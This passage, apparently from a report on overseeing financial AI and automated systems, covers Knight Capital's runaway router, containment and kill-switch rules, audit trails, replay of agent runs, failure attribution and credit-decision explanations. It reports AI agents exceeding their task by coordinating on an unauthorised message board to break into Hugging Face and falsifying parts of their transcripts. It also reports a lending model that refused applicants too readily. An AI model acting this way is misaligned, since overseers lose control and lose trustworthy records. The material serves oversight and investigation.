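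From about 8:01 that morning, Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, orders carrying the flag activated Power Peg on the eighth server. Power Peg had no working counter, so it kept sending orders for shares Knight had already bought or sold.

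The router produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. Senior staff saw large positions building up in an account that had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen lagged when trading was heavy and did not display the limits, so staff had to know them already.

Knight's technicians tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This made the problem worse, because Power Peg was still on those servers too, and orders carrying the flag now activated it there.

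This was conventional software, with no AI involved. The technicians could change the live system but didn't know what was wrong with it, so they acted on a guess. To disconnect the router, they would have needed to know only that it was sending orders no customer wanted. The SEC found that Knight lacked adequate procedures for such an incident and needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

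Knight also had a warning the previous October, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate live prices and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but did not ask whether other systems could send erroneous orders. Our lender would make the same mistake if it repaired its utilisation feed and left its income feed unchecked.

### An AI lender that became too cautious

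Knight's router was clearly malfunctioning, but with an AI system, people may disagree about whether there was an error at all. Upstart runs a US lending platform whose AI models assess loan applicants. Upstart (2025) told investors that it received more than 2 million applications in the third quarter of 2025, but that its models responded to macroeconomic signals by approving fewer people and raising interest rates. Its conversion rate, roughly the share of applications that become loans, fell from 23.9% to 20.6%.

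Upstart made 428,056 loans that quarter. At the earlier conversion rate it would have made about 69,000 more, though some of those applicants may have turned down a more expensive offer, and some might not have repaid.

In the results announcement from Upstart (2025), chief executive Dave Girouard said that the platform was "performing exactly as designed". But according to Pape, in *Upstart stock drops as AI model ‘overreacts’ to macro signals*, published by American Banker, he also admitted that the model was "overreacting". The article quoted another executive, Gu, who blamed outside volatility but also the model's design and sampling variance. Shareholders have since sued. Pomerantz LLP's *Pomerantz Law Firm Announces the Filing of a Class Action Against Upstart* (2026), a notice seeking investors for the case, summarises their unproven allegations that the model frequently overreacted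 to bad economic signals and that the company misled investors about it.

Upstart could see from its conversion rate that its model had become stricter, but not whether the extra strictness was a mistake. A manager who waits for agreement on that may wait months while the system keeps refusing people. It is better to decide beforehand how large a change will trigger a pause, so that people can debate the question while the system is paused.

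### Stopping the harm before finding the cause

Containment means stopping an error from causing further harm before anyone knows its cause. The lender has to plan for it in advance.

The lender first has to decide who may stop the system, including at night and at weekends. Stopping the system should be easier than restarting it. For example, the lender could let any reviewer who sees several strange refusals pause all refusals for two hours, but let only the manager or a named deputy switch them back on. The system could also pause itself if the number of utilisation jumps passes a limit and nobody responds.

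The manager must next decide how much to stop. At five minutes a file, replacing the whole system with human reviewers would take more than 100 people, while checking only the 3,050 refusals would take about 32. Checking only the 150 refusals with a large jump in utilisation would take two, but the manager can choose this option only if he already suspects the feed. If he doesn't know the cause, he should pause all refusals and narrow the pause as he learns more. He should also quickly check whether the fault works in the other direction, because if the feed reports some people's 0.9 as 0.3, the lender is still making loans that it shouldn't.

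In October 2026, US banks partly blocked AI agents from customer accounts after reports that some agents had tried to do things their users hadn't asked for. The banks acted although there were no confirmed reports of customers losing money. According to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*, Citi doesn't let outside agents log in to accounts or make transactions, but customers can still authorise limited access to their information through approved providers.

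Some of the lender's actions are easier to reverse than others. It can cancel a letter still in the queue. It can follow a refusal with an apology and an offer, but by then the applicant may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate. Money it has already lent is much harder to get back. So the manager should first hold everything that hasn't gone out, including decisions the system has already made. Switching off the model would not be enough if a separate program went on sending the letters. The lender could also routinely hold every refusal for a day and check for jumps before any letter went out, though about 3,000 people would then wait a day longer to hear that they had been refused.

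Repairing the system might destroy evidence, although holding letters does not. Before anyone reinstalls software, corrects the feed or runs applications again, someone should copy the incoming data, settings, software version and decisions, and ask the supplier to preserve its own records. The lender will need them for its audit trail, the time-stamped record it can use to reconstruct each decision.

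Then a fallback process takes over, such as human review, an older model, or the same model without the utilisation figure. Knight's experience shows that going back to an earlier version isn't always safe. Removing an input can also cause trouble, because some models treat a missing value as zero and others as a bad sign. The lender should test the fallback in advance, and restart the main system on a small share of applications first.

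### What trading rules require

Securities regulators have turned many of these ideas into law. Their rules cover trading firms, not consumer lenders, but they show what a regulator can demand of a business whose errors multiply quickly.

In the United States, the main rule is the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), which the SEC adopted in 2010 for brokers with direct access to exchanges. According to the SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), brokers must have controls designed to block orders that would exceed pre-set credit or capital limits, or that look erroneous or duplicated. These controls must be automated if any electronic system is involved in carrying out a trade. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

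The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which introduced the rule, also requires surveillance staff to receive immediate reports of completed trades. With limited exceptions, the broker must keep the controls under its direct and exclusive control. It can use another company's tools, but SEC staff say it can't rely only on the supplier's assurance that they work.

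The rule already applied to Knight in 2012. Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied it. But the review mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013). Firms still fall short. FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, has found failings such as unreasonable capital limits and reliance on suppliers' controls that firms don't understand (FINRA, *Market Access Rule*).

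The European Union's rules cover stopping in more detail. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), known as RTS 6, requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality", the ability to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately. Firms must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Cancelling unexecuted orders doesn't undo completed trades, just as holding back the lender's unsent letters doesn't recall the ones already sent.

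RTS 6 covers detection and authority as well:

- Monitoring systems must produce alerts within five seconds of the relevant event.
- Both the trader in charge and an independent risk function must monitor trading in real time.
- After a set number of repeated executions, the trading system must be disabled automatically until a designated employee re-enables it.
- Compliance staff must be able at all times to reach someone who can use the kill functionality, or have direct access to it themselves.
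- Firms must test their emergency contact procedures, including those for outside trading hours.

An automatic limit on repeated executions might have stopped Knight's router while the technicians were still looking for the fault. The lender doesn't need five-second alerts, but it could adopt the other measures with little change.

*Kill functionality* (2017), from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), says that one decision must be enough to withdraw all of a firm's orders or any subset of them, though firms don't need a single button connected to every system. ESMA (2026) has since published a briefing for supervisors on algorithmic trading that also touches on AI. The law firm CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* notes that the briefing is non-binding.

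### Stopping can harm customers too

A full stop for one day would delay 10,000 applications to prevent 50 wrong refusals, or 200 delays for each refusal prevented. Trading firms face a similar problem, because suddenly withdrawing from a market can disrupt it for everyone else. RTS 6 therefore requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading conditions, and ESMA recommends shutting it down gradually.

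This is a good reason for the lender to prepare partial stops. If it holds only the 150 refusals with a large jump in utilisation, the hold delays two other people for each person it protects, and two reviewers can clear the files in a day.

On the first morning, the manager won't know whether the fault affects 50 people or 5,000. Pausing the system for an hour gives the engineers time to estimate the scale of the problem. If applications arrive evenly around the clock, the pause delays about 400 of them by an hour or less. That delay is minor compared with the harm the system could do if it kept running during the investigation, some of which may be permanent.

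The objection is strongest when the fallback is worse than the faulty system. The fault makes 0.5% of decisions wrong. If hurried human reviewers would wrongly refuse 1% of applicants, sending them all 10,000 applications would double the number of people harmed, even if every application could be reviewed on time. The manager therefore needs to know the fallback's error rate before switching to it.

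## How can an overseer reconstruct what the system did?

Suppose the lender's alarm goes off on a Tuesday, when 150 refused applicants have a large jump in utilisation instead of the usual 100 or so. The manager holds the refusals, and his engineers copy the data, settings and decisions before they repair anything. He suspects the supplier's feed, but the lender also installed a new version of its model on Monday evening and changed its minimum-income rule at midnight.

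### Tracing the wrong refusals

The investigators first put events in order. They convert all times to one time zone, since the supplier's clock may be hours ahead of the lender's. They can't tell from the refusals exactly when the trouble began, because a rise from 100 to 150 a day is only a rise from about four to six an hour, which can happen by chance. So they list every change they know of since the last normal day. The list includes the new model and the new income rule, but not the supplier's software update on Monday night, because the supplier told nobody about it.

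They then recover what the system received. For each refusal, they need the utilisation figure the lender received from the supplier and the figure the model used, because the lender's software may have converted the number or filled in a missing value. In all 150 cases the two figures match, so the lender's software didn't introduce the error.

They also need the exact versions of everything that turned those figures into decisions, including the model, the code that prepares its inputs, the cut-off score and the lending rules. If the system used a language model, they also need the prompt (its written instructions) and settings.

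Now they can replay the decisions by running the same system on the recorded inputs and checking whether it does the same thing. They start with some decisions from the previous week. If those don't come out as recorded, the replay itself is faulty. Once the replay works, they rerun Tuesday's 150 refusals, changing one factor at a time and keeping everything else as it was. Methods that estimate how much each input contributed to a score can help them choose which factor to try first.

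| What the investigators change | Applicants still refused, out of 150 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 150 |
| Back to the previous model | 150 |
| Back to the previous income rule | 150 |
| Last month's utilisation figures | 20 |
| Correct utilisation figures for Tuesday | 100 |

Using the old model or the old rule makes no difference. Using last month's utilisation figures reverses 130 refusals, but this doesn't show that all 130 were wrong, because about 100 of these people really had borrowed more since then. To find the errors, the investigators need the correct figures for Tuesday.

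One applicant sends her card statements. She owes £1,800 and has three cards with a limit of £2,000 each, so her utilisation is 1,800 / 6,000, or 0.3. The lender shows this to the supplier, whose engineers find that their update has been leaving out unused cards from one bank. Two of her cards fit that description, so the supplier divided 1,800 by 2,000 and sent 0.9. When the supplier runs its old software on Tuesday's data, it gets the correct figures, and 50 of the 150 refusals become approvals. Leaving out unused cards can only raise a person's utilisation, so the lender can conclude that this fault didn't make anyone look safer than they were.

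Changing one factor at a time can mislead investigators when there are two faults. If the new model and the bad feed had each been enough to cause a refusal, correcting only one would still have led to a refusal, and the investigators might have wrongly ruled out both. When no single change reverses a decision, they should try changing two factors together.

The supplier's update triggered the wrong refusals that began on Tuesday, but it doesn't explain why a supplier's mistake could reach the lender's customers. The lender had no check on incoming figures, and its contract didn't require the supplier to announce changes. The manager had approved the feed without asking how anyone would notice a fault. A replay can't reveal these organisational causes, so investigators look for them in contracts, e-mails, approval records and interviews. If the lender fixes only the trigger, another update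 from a supplier could cause similar refusals.

### What should the audit trail contain?

The investigators could rule out the lender's own software only because the lender had kept both the figure it received and the figure it used. An audit trail for a scoring model consists mostly of such values, with their times and versions.

An overseer needs a longer record for an AI agent because the agent chooses its own steps. Suppose the lender replaced its model with an agent that reads bank statements, looks up credit records, asks a second agent to check the applicant's income and then sends the letter. Its decision might depend on which statement it opened, or on a mistake in the second agent's reply.

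The table below draws on two sources. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects detailed records of 220 failed runs by agent systems, and *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) describes what a firm needs to keep to replay an agent's work. The rows on permissions and people include material that is in neither source.

| What investigators need to know | Record for a scoring model | Extra record for an AI agent |
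|---|---|---|
| Order of events | Application number and the time of each event | A number for each run and step, with retries kept separate from first attempts |
| Inputs | Each value as received and as used, with its source | The full text the agent had before it at each step, and the version of every document it retrieved |
| Versions | Model, input code, cut-off score and lending rules | Prompts, tool definitions, model settings and the list of agents involved |
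| Outputs | Score, decision and stated reasons | Each agent's output, messages between agents, and how the software interpreted them |
| Actions | Letters sent and accounts changed | Every tool call, with its inputs, results and errors |
| Permissions | Who could change the model or its rules | What the agent could read or do at the time, and any action the software blocked |
| People | Reviews, overrides and changes to settings | Each approval, who gave it and what that person could see |

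The log should record what happened, which can differ from what the engineers intended. In the experiments that Khatchadourian analysed, the logs listed a temperature of zero for the Claude models, but the software had never sent that setting, which controls how random a language model's output is. The software also filled in a default decision whenever it couldn't find a valid one in a model's answer, and the logs didn't mark these cases. If the lender's software refused applicants by default in the same way, investigators could spend days looking for the model's reasons for a refusal that came from the software.

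A log can also look regular when important parts are missing. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) deleted tool calls from the records of 48 runs by two small models. The records of repeated runs still matched completely because the same calls were missing from each. A check of the file format accepted every damaged record, and a check for required tools caught only half of them. Comparing the records with a second log, made when each tool finished, caught them all. But the same program produced both logs, so a fault in it could have affected both. The lender would do better to compare its agent's log with records from the systems the agent used, such as the credit bureau's list of requests.

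### Why might a replay give a different answer?

A conventional scoring model normally gives the same score for the same inputs, so the lender could easily replay Tuesday's refusals. Language models are harder to replay because they usually choose each word partly at random. Engineers can reduce that randomness by setting the temperature to zero, but the output may still vary for other reasons.

Some differences between repeated runs come from rounding. Computers round numbers, so adding them in a different order can give a slightly different total. A supplier's servers process requests from many customers in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the calculations. A tiny difference may change which word the model picks, and that word then affects the rest of the answer. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which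 a large model at temperature zero gave 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests.

The supplier may also change the model or the software around it without changing the model's name. Khatchadourian and Franco mention Anthropic's September 2025 report that an error in the software that picks words caused odd answers, but only at certain batch sizes. A customer who got a strange answer and reran the request the next day might have got a normal one. Suppliers also retire old models, after which an exact replay is impossible unless someone has kept a copy.

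Outside data changes too. If an agent looked up an applicant's debts on Tuesday and investigators rerun it on Friday, she may have paid off a card in between. Khatchadourian therefore separates a live rerun, in which the agent calls its tools again, from a controlled replay, in which investigators give it the stored responses. During a replay, the agent may still request something it didn't request the first time, so investigators have to decide in advance what it will receive in that case.

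### How consistent are language models in financial work?

Khatchadourian and Franco tested five models on three tasks: answering questions about company filings, writing database queries and summarising information for clients. They ran each task 16 times under each condition, for 480 runs in all. The table shows the percentage of outputs that were identical at temperature zero.

| Model | Questions about filings | Database queries | Client summaries |
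|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite-3-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | 56% | 100% | 87.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

They conclude that banks should use small models for regulated work, but the evidence for that is weak. They compared only five models, from different makers, which isn't enough to show that size is the cause. GPT-OSS-120B was also more consistent on database queries when some randomness was added (31% at a temperature of 0.2), which suggests that results from 16 runs vary a lot by chance. The test was also very strict, since it counted two answers with the same meaning but different punctuation as different.

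For agents, the steps matter as well as the answer. *Replayable Financial Agents* covers 2,957 runs on invented cases, in which agents investigated suspicious transactions or dealt with errors in financial data. On the data errors, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs for 84% of cases, but used the same tools in the same order for only 26%. In one case with a negative trade price, the agent decided to quarantine the record in all three runs, but only one run included a call to a human. A manager could not have relied on a replay to find out whether the agent had alerted anyone.

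Newer models show the same pattern. In July 2026, Khatchadourian's *DFAH-Bench* tested GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of 100 similar cases. On average, about 95% of GPT-5.6 Terra's runs and 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's agreed with the most common decision for their case. Agreement fell to 51.5% and 45%, respectively, when the comparison covered every tool call with its inputs and results. The lowest possible figure with three runs is 33%. Some of the differences were only in wording, but others changed the information the agent had. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 used the same four tools in the same order each time, but one run used a different search term and found no history, while the other two found a record of 50 earlier cases.

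An investigator replaying a language model needs many runs. Suppose an agent refused an applicant whom it would approve nine times in ten. There is about a 73% chance (0.9³) that three replays would all end in approval, and the investigator might wrongly conclude that something else caused the refusal. He would need 29 replays for a 95% chance of seeing at least one refusal. To test a possible cause, he should compare refusal rates. If the agent refuses her in 40 of 100 runs with a utilisation of 0.9 and in 10 of 100 with 0.3, the higher utilisation made a refusal much more likely, though he still can't be certain that it caused the one she received. He has to use the log to establish what the agent did on the day.

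Consistency is also no evidence that a decision was right. The lender's scoring model would have refused the same 50 people every time. In all three runs, one of the small models in *DFAH-Bench* wrongly recommended investigating a discrepancy that it should have escalated under the rules.

### Can software find the step that went wrong?

An agent's log may run to hundreds of steps, so researchers have tried to get language models to find the mistake. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark called Who&When, with 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents work together. The task is to name the agent responsible and the "decisive error", the earliest step where a correction would have made the system succeed. The lender's investigators applied the same kind of test when they corrected the utilisation figures, but Zhang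 and colleagues relied on expert judgement instead of running the systems again.

Three experts spent about 84 hours finding these steps by hand in the 184 failures, or 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers. The software did much worse. At best, it named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. On logs from a carefully hand-built system, it named the right step less than 9% of the time at best.

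Results have improved since. *FALAT* (2026), which follows the dependencies between steps, identified the right step in 46% of cases on the automatically generated systems and 29.1% on the hand-built one. In October 2026, Liao, Zhai and colleagues reported in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that their method beat the previous best by 4.4 and 3.45 percentage points respectively. It traces how an error spreads from step to step, selects up to four candidate steps, and asks a model whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure. Even so, an investigator who relied on FALAT for the hand-built system would look at the wrong step about seven times in ten.

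Fuller records make errors easier to trace. The Who&When logs contain what each agent produced but leave out much of what it received, and Chen and colleagues judged that developers couldn't reliably find the cause in at least 21% of its cases. On their own benchmark, a model with the full record found the faulty step 30% of the time, compared with 17% without the agents' inputs and the description of the system. Letting the model also rerun the system from suspicious steps raised the figure from 30% to 33%. In these tests, having the inputs and system description helped much more than being able to rerun the system.

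*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) also warns that the position of the correct answer can distort the scores. If most decisive errors come early in the logs, a program that always guesses an early step will score well without analysing the log. Some failures may have no single correct answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that language models did well when the test accepted several reasonable views of the cause and let the model answer several times. Some newer tests avoid disagreement over the correct answer by planting the errors. *CatchBench* (2026) describes one, Who&When Pro, which has 12,326 runs with mistakes that researchers inserted at known points. However, planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

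The choice of definition also affects who gets the blame. Zhang and colleagues look for the earliest decisive error, which at the lender would be the supplier's bad figure. Chen and colleagues say that if a later checker was supposed to catch a mistake and missed it, the decisive step is the missed check. If the lender's written policy requires reviewers to verify utilisation, this second definition could place the error with a reviewer who had five minutes and nothing to compare the figure with. Software that uses it could produce moral crumple zones automatically. The lender can use such tools to choose which steps to examine first, but it should test their suggestions by replay and decide separately who is accountable.

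### An investigation with 1,200 agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outsiders spend six days at the company investigating the agents' behaviour. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found.

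About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 had joined the attack. Reading the messages and files at one a minute would take one person about 146 eight-hour days. The investigators also had around 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of words or word fragments long.

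They identified the two models behind nearly all the activity, worked out the order of the main events, and traced how agents had divided up the work. They also found that some agents recognised the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. To test whether their records were complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. The lender could likewise pick 100 refusal letters at random and check whether it can find the full record behind each.

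Other things remained uncertain:

- The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI supplied.
- Most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity, and some communication had taken place elsewhere.
- Agents had falsified some entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The examples the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones.
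- The main model was not available to run. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

OpenAI may have had good reasons to lock away a model that had just taken part in an attack, but doing so prevented investigators from testing how it would have behaved under other conditions. A firm can avoid that conflict by keeping a sealed copy that investigators may run in isolation. The falsified entries are a reason to store the audit trail where the agent can't write to it.

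The investigators also had to rely on AI for most of the analysis because there was so much material. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model made errors that they didn't notice for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR found no specific case of the model lying but wasn't confident that its investigators would have noticed one. The investigators think that human researchers with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but they could not have done the work in six days without AI.

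The first visits also show how much an investigation depends on who selects the evidence. The investigators began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limitations of this selection, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which they already had. They then substantially expanded and revised their report.

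### What can a firm get from its supplier?

OpenAI invited the investigators in and answered their questions, but it also set the scope, which excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, and could remove non-public information from the report. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation requires that investigators can run every model involved, get complete transcripts or working copies of the environment, interview staff, and search training data for similar behaviour. An ordinary customer is unlikely to get all that from a large AI company.

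The lender can collect some evidence without anyone's permission, including everything it sends to a supplier and everything it gets back. It could also prove that the feed was wrong by checking it for people whose utilisation it already knows, but only the supplier could explain that its update had dropped certain cards.

A supplier of language models may return the name of the model that answered each request, and the lender should record it. But the name alone doesn't prove that the supplier used the same model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) or the same surrounding software.

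For the rest, the lender depends on its contract. It should ask for:

- advance notice of changes, and a dated list of past ones;
- a promise to preserve records as soon as the lender reports a problem;
- access to old versions, or a promise to rerun them on the lender's behalf;
- engineers who will answer questions during an investigation;
- the same commitments from any company the supplier itself depends on.

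TechRadar's *Financial Services’ next AI risk is the workflow nobody can explain*, an opinion piece by an executive at the automation company UiPath, argues that a regulated firm must be able to get enough information from outside services to investigate an outcome. UiPath has an interest in this argument because it sells software for tracking such workflows, but regulators share the concern. IOSCO's toolkit, as Mondaq summarises it, warns that complex AI systems can make the root cause of an incident harder to find, and lists record-keeping and dependence on third parties among the areas supervisors may examine.

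A small lender may lack the bargaining power to get these terms. It can then choose another supplier, or use the service only where its own records would be enough to investigate an error. If it accepts the service anyway, the manager should record that decision, because he may later have to explain why he relied on a system he couldn't investigate.

### Logging and privacy

A full audit trail is also a detailed file on every applicant. An agent that reads bank statements may see medical bills, gifts to a church or payments from a relative, and a complete log would keep all of them. Thieves could exploit this information, and the lender's own marketing staff might be tempted to use it. European data protection law generally requires organisations to keep only the personal data they need, and only for as long as they need it, but separate record-keeping duties may require a lender to keep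 some of this data.

The lender can reduce the conflict by storing names separately from the rest of the record, limiting access to investigators, and logging every time someone opens a file. It can also keep one copy of each document and cite its version number in the system's log, so that ten steps that used the same bank statement don't produce ten copies. Khatchadourian and Franco's test system recorded which version of a document collection each answer used, so that someone could replay the answer after the documents changed.

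An overseer needs the recorded values themselves, not only their hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data, and it changes if the data changes. Khatchadourian points out that a hash can show that a value has changed but not what it was. If the lender had kept only hashes of its utilisation figures, it could have confirmed that a file was unaltered but couldn't have seen the 0.9.

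Deleting records early is risky because some errors are discovered late. An applicant might learn that her data was wrong only when she applies for a mortgage a year later. Keeping full records only for refusals would also leave out evidence of faults that make risky borrowers look safe, because those borrowers would be approved. The lender could keep the score, inputs and version numbers for every decision until the period for complaints has passed, and delete bulkier material such as full bank statements sooner unless someone has disputed the decision. Some later investigations would then fail for lack of evidence, and the manager should decide with the lender's privacy staff how much of that risk to accept.

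## How far can an overseer explain why the system did it?

The investigators now know that the supplier's update caused the 50 wrong refusals. The lender still has to explain those refusals to other people, and "why did the system do it?" can mean several things.

A regulator reviewing the system before launch would want to know which inputs the model uses and how it generally turns them into a score. An applicant wants to know why the model produced this particular output for her. A board may ask why the lender relied on the system at all, which is a question about people's judgement and the evidence they had. A good answer to one of these questions can be useless for another. An applicant who receives a long technical description of the model still won't know why it refused her. An engineer who can account for every point of her score may not know why the manager approved the feed.

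### A model simple enough to read

A person can follow an inherently interpretable model directly, without separate software to explain it. Short decision trees are one example, and scorecards that add up points are another. Suppose the lender uses this scorecard:

score = 560 + 2*I* − 100*U* + 5*Y*

*I* is annual income in thousands of pounds, *U* is credit utilisation, and *Y* is the number of years at the current address. The lender approves anyone who scores at least 600. The formula fully explains how the model works. Each extra £1,000 of income adds two points, each year at the current address adds five, and using all of one's available credit lowers the score by 100 points compared with using none.

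One of the 50 wrongly refused applicants earns £35,000 and has lived at her address for two years. The supplier reported her utilisation as 0.9, so she scored 560 + 70 − 90 + 10 = 550.

The manager can't yet give the main reason she was refused, even with the formula in front of him. Utilisation is the only input that took points away, but a higher income would have given her more points. The lender has to compare her with somebody else to decide which input mattered most.

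### Shapley values

The usual method, Shapley-value attribution, comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a joint gain fairly among several players. The method treats the model's inputs as the players and divides the gap between the applicant's score and the comparison person's score among them. It starts with the comparison person's record, switches the inputs one at a time to the applicant's values, and measures how much each switch changes the score. The size of each change can depend on the order of the switches, so the method averages over all possible orders.

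For a model with *n* inputs, the contribution of input *i* is:

φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

*S* is a set of inputs that doesn't include *i*, and |*S*| is the number of inputs in it. *v*(*S*) is the score of a mixed record, which takes the inputs in *S* from the applicant and the rest from the comparison person. The second bracket is the change in score when *i* also switches to the applicant's value. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* switch before *i*. With three inputs in total and one in *S*, that share is 1! × 1! / 3!, or 1/6. The sum covers every *S*, and the contributions always add up to the whole gap between the scores.

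The order doesn't matter in the lender's formula, because the effect of each input doesn't depend on the others. Each contribution is the input's weight times the difference between the two people's values. The table compares the applicant with the average of everyone who applied, and then with the average of people the lender approved for a loan as large as the one she wanted. She asked for more than most applicants, and people who borrow that much from this lender earn more and use more of their available credit.

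| | Income (£000) | Utilisation | Years at address | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant, as recorded | 35 | 0.9 | 2 | 550 |
| Average applicant | 40 | 0.4 | 6 | 630 |
| *Contributions to the gap* | −10 | −50 | −20 | −80 |
| Average person approved for a similar loan | 60 | 0.5 | 7 | 665 |
| *Contributions to the gap* | −50 | −40 | −25 | −115 |
| The applicant, with her true utilisation | 35 | 0.3 | 2 | 610 |

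### The main reason depends on the comparison

She lost most of her points through utilisation when compared with the average applicant, but through income when compared with the average person approved for a similar loan. The model, her record and her score are the same in both comparisons.

Both answers are correct. If the lender replaced her utilisation with the average applicant's and changed nothing else, she would score exactly 600 and get the loan. Replacing only her income or only her years at address would not be enough. If the lender instead used the averages for people approved for similar loans, replacing her income alone would bring her to 600, but replacing either of the other two inputs alone would not.

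So the lender has to choose a comparison and defend the choice. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue for a comparison close to the pass mark, because a refused applicant wants to know where she fell short. Comparing her with the average person approved for a similar loan, who scores 665, would explain a gap of 115 points when she missed the pass mark by 50.

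The leading reason for refusing an applicant can depend on which people near the pass mark the applicant is compared with. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, used artificial credit records to compare each of 400 refused applicants with 50 people who had only just passed, and repeated the exercise in five simulations. They first chose the 50 at random from those near the pass mark, then chose those whom the model treated as most similar to the applicant. Changing the selection method changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants.

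One borrower had a serious recent late payment and was using 53% of her available credit. Her late payment was the leading reason when she was compared with a random group. When she was compared with similar borrowers, the leading reason became her card borrowing, because everyone in that group had also paid late. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was unusually large. They also replaced their fitted model with the true formula behind the simulated defaults, keeping the comparison groups the same, and the leading reason changed in only about 7% of cases. In this simulation, the choice of comparison group affected the stated reason much more than the model's inaccuracy did.

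A lender that chooses its comparison after a complaint could pick whichever one gives the reason that is hardest to dispute. It should choose the comparison in advance, write down why, and use it for everybody.

### A faithful explanation of a wrong decision

A faithful explanation names the factors that produced the output, not just plausible ones. Both explanations above are faithful, because the model did use a utilisation of 0.9, but neither reveals that the figure was false. With her true utilisation of 0.3, she would have scored 610, and her use of credit would have added 10 points relative to the average applicant instead of subtracting 50.

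If the refusal letter gives high use of available credit as the main reason, she may notice the error, since she knows what she owes. But if it gives low income, she has nothing to dispute, because she does earn £35,000. Attribution methods analyse what a model did with its inputs and can't check whether the inputs are true. The lender could reduce this problem cheaply by printing the recorded figures next to the reasons, so every applicant can check them.

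An error can be even harder to find when a model's inputs interact. Shanklin and colleagues give an example with a risk score, where higher is worse. A short credit history and high utilisation together add 4 to the score, but neither has any effect without the other. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other inputs. Shapley values average each factor's effect over every order in which the factors could be added. Short history and high utilisation each add 4 when they come second of the pair and nothing when they come first, so each has a Shapley value of 2. A letter with room for two reasons would therefore list late payments and credit enquiries, even though correcting the utilisation alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the utilisation figure were wrong, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check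 it.

When two problems are each enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place. A lender that ranked reasons by the effect of correcting each one alone would therefore give neither problem any weight. Shanklin and colleagues don't conclude that lenders should use this method.

Researchers' tests of faithfulness can contradict each other. In one test, researchers remove the factors an explanation names and check whether support for the output falls. In another, they keep only those factors and check whether the support remains. Suppose an applicant has two problems, each of which is enough for a refusal, and the explanation names one of them. The explanation fails the first test because the other problem still causes a refusal, but it passes the second because the named problem is enough by itself. An auditor who reports that an explanation is "faithful" therefore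 needs to say which test it passed.

### What would have changed the decision?

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have led to a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell made the case for this approach in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). The applicant was 50 points short, so the lender could tell her that it would have approved her in any of these cases:

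- her income had been £60,000;
- her utilisation had been 0.4;
- she had lived at her address for 12 years;
- her income had been £40,000, her utilisation 0.6, and her time at the address four years.

She can understand any of these without knowing the formula, and the lender doesn't have to choose someone to compare her with. The statement about utilisation would also have exposed the error, because her utilisation was already below 0.4.

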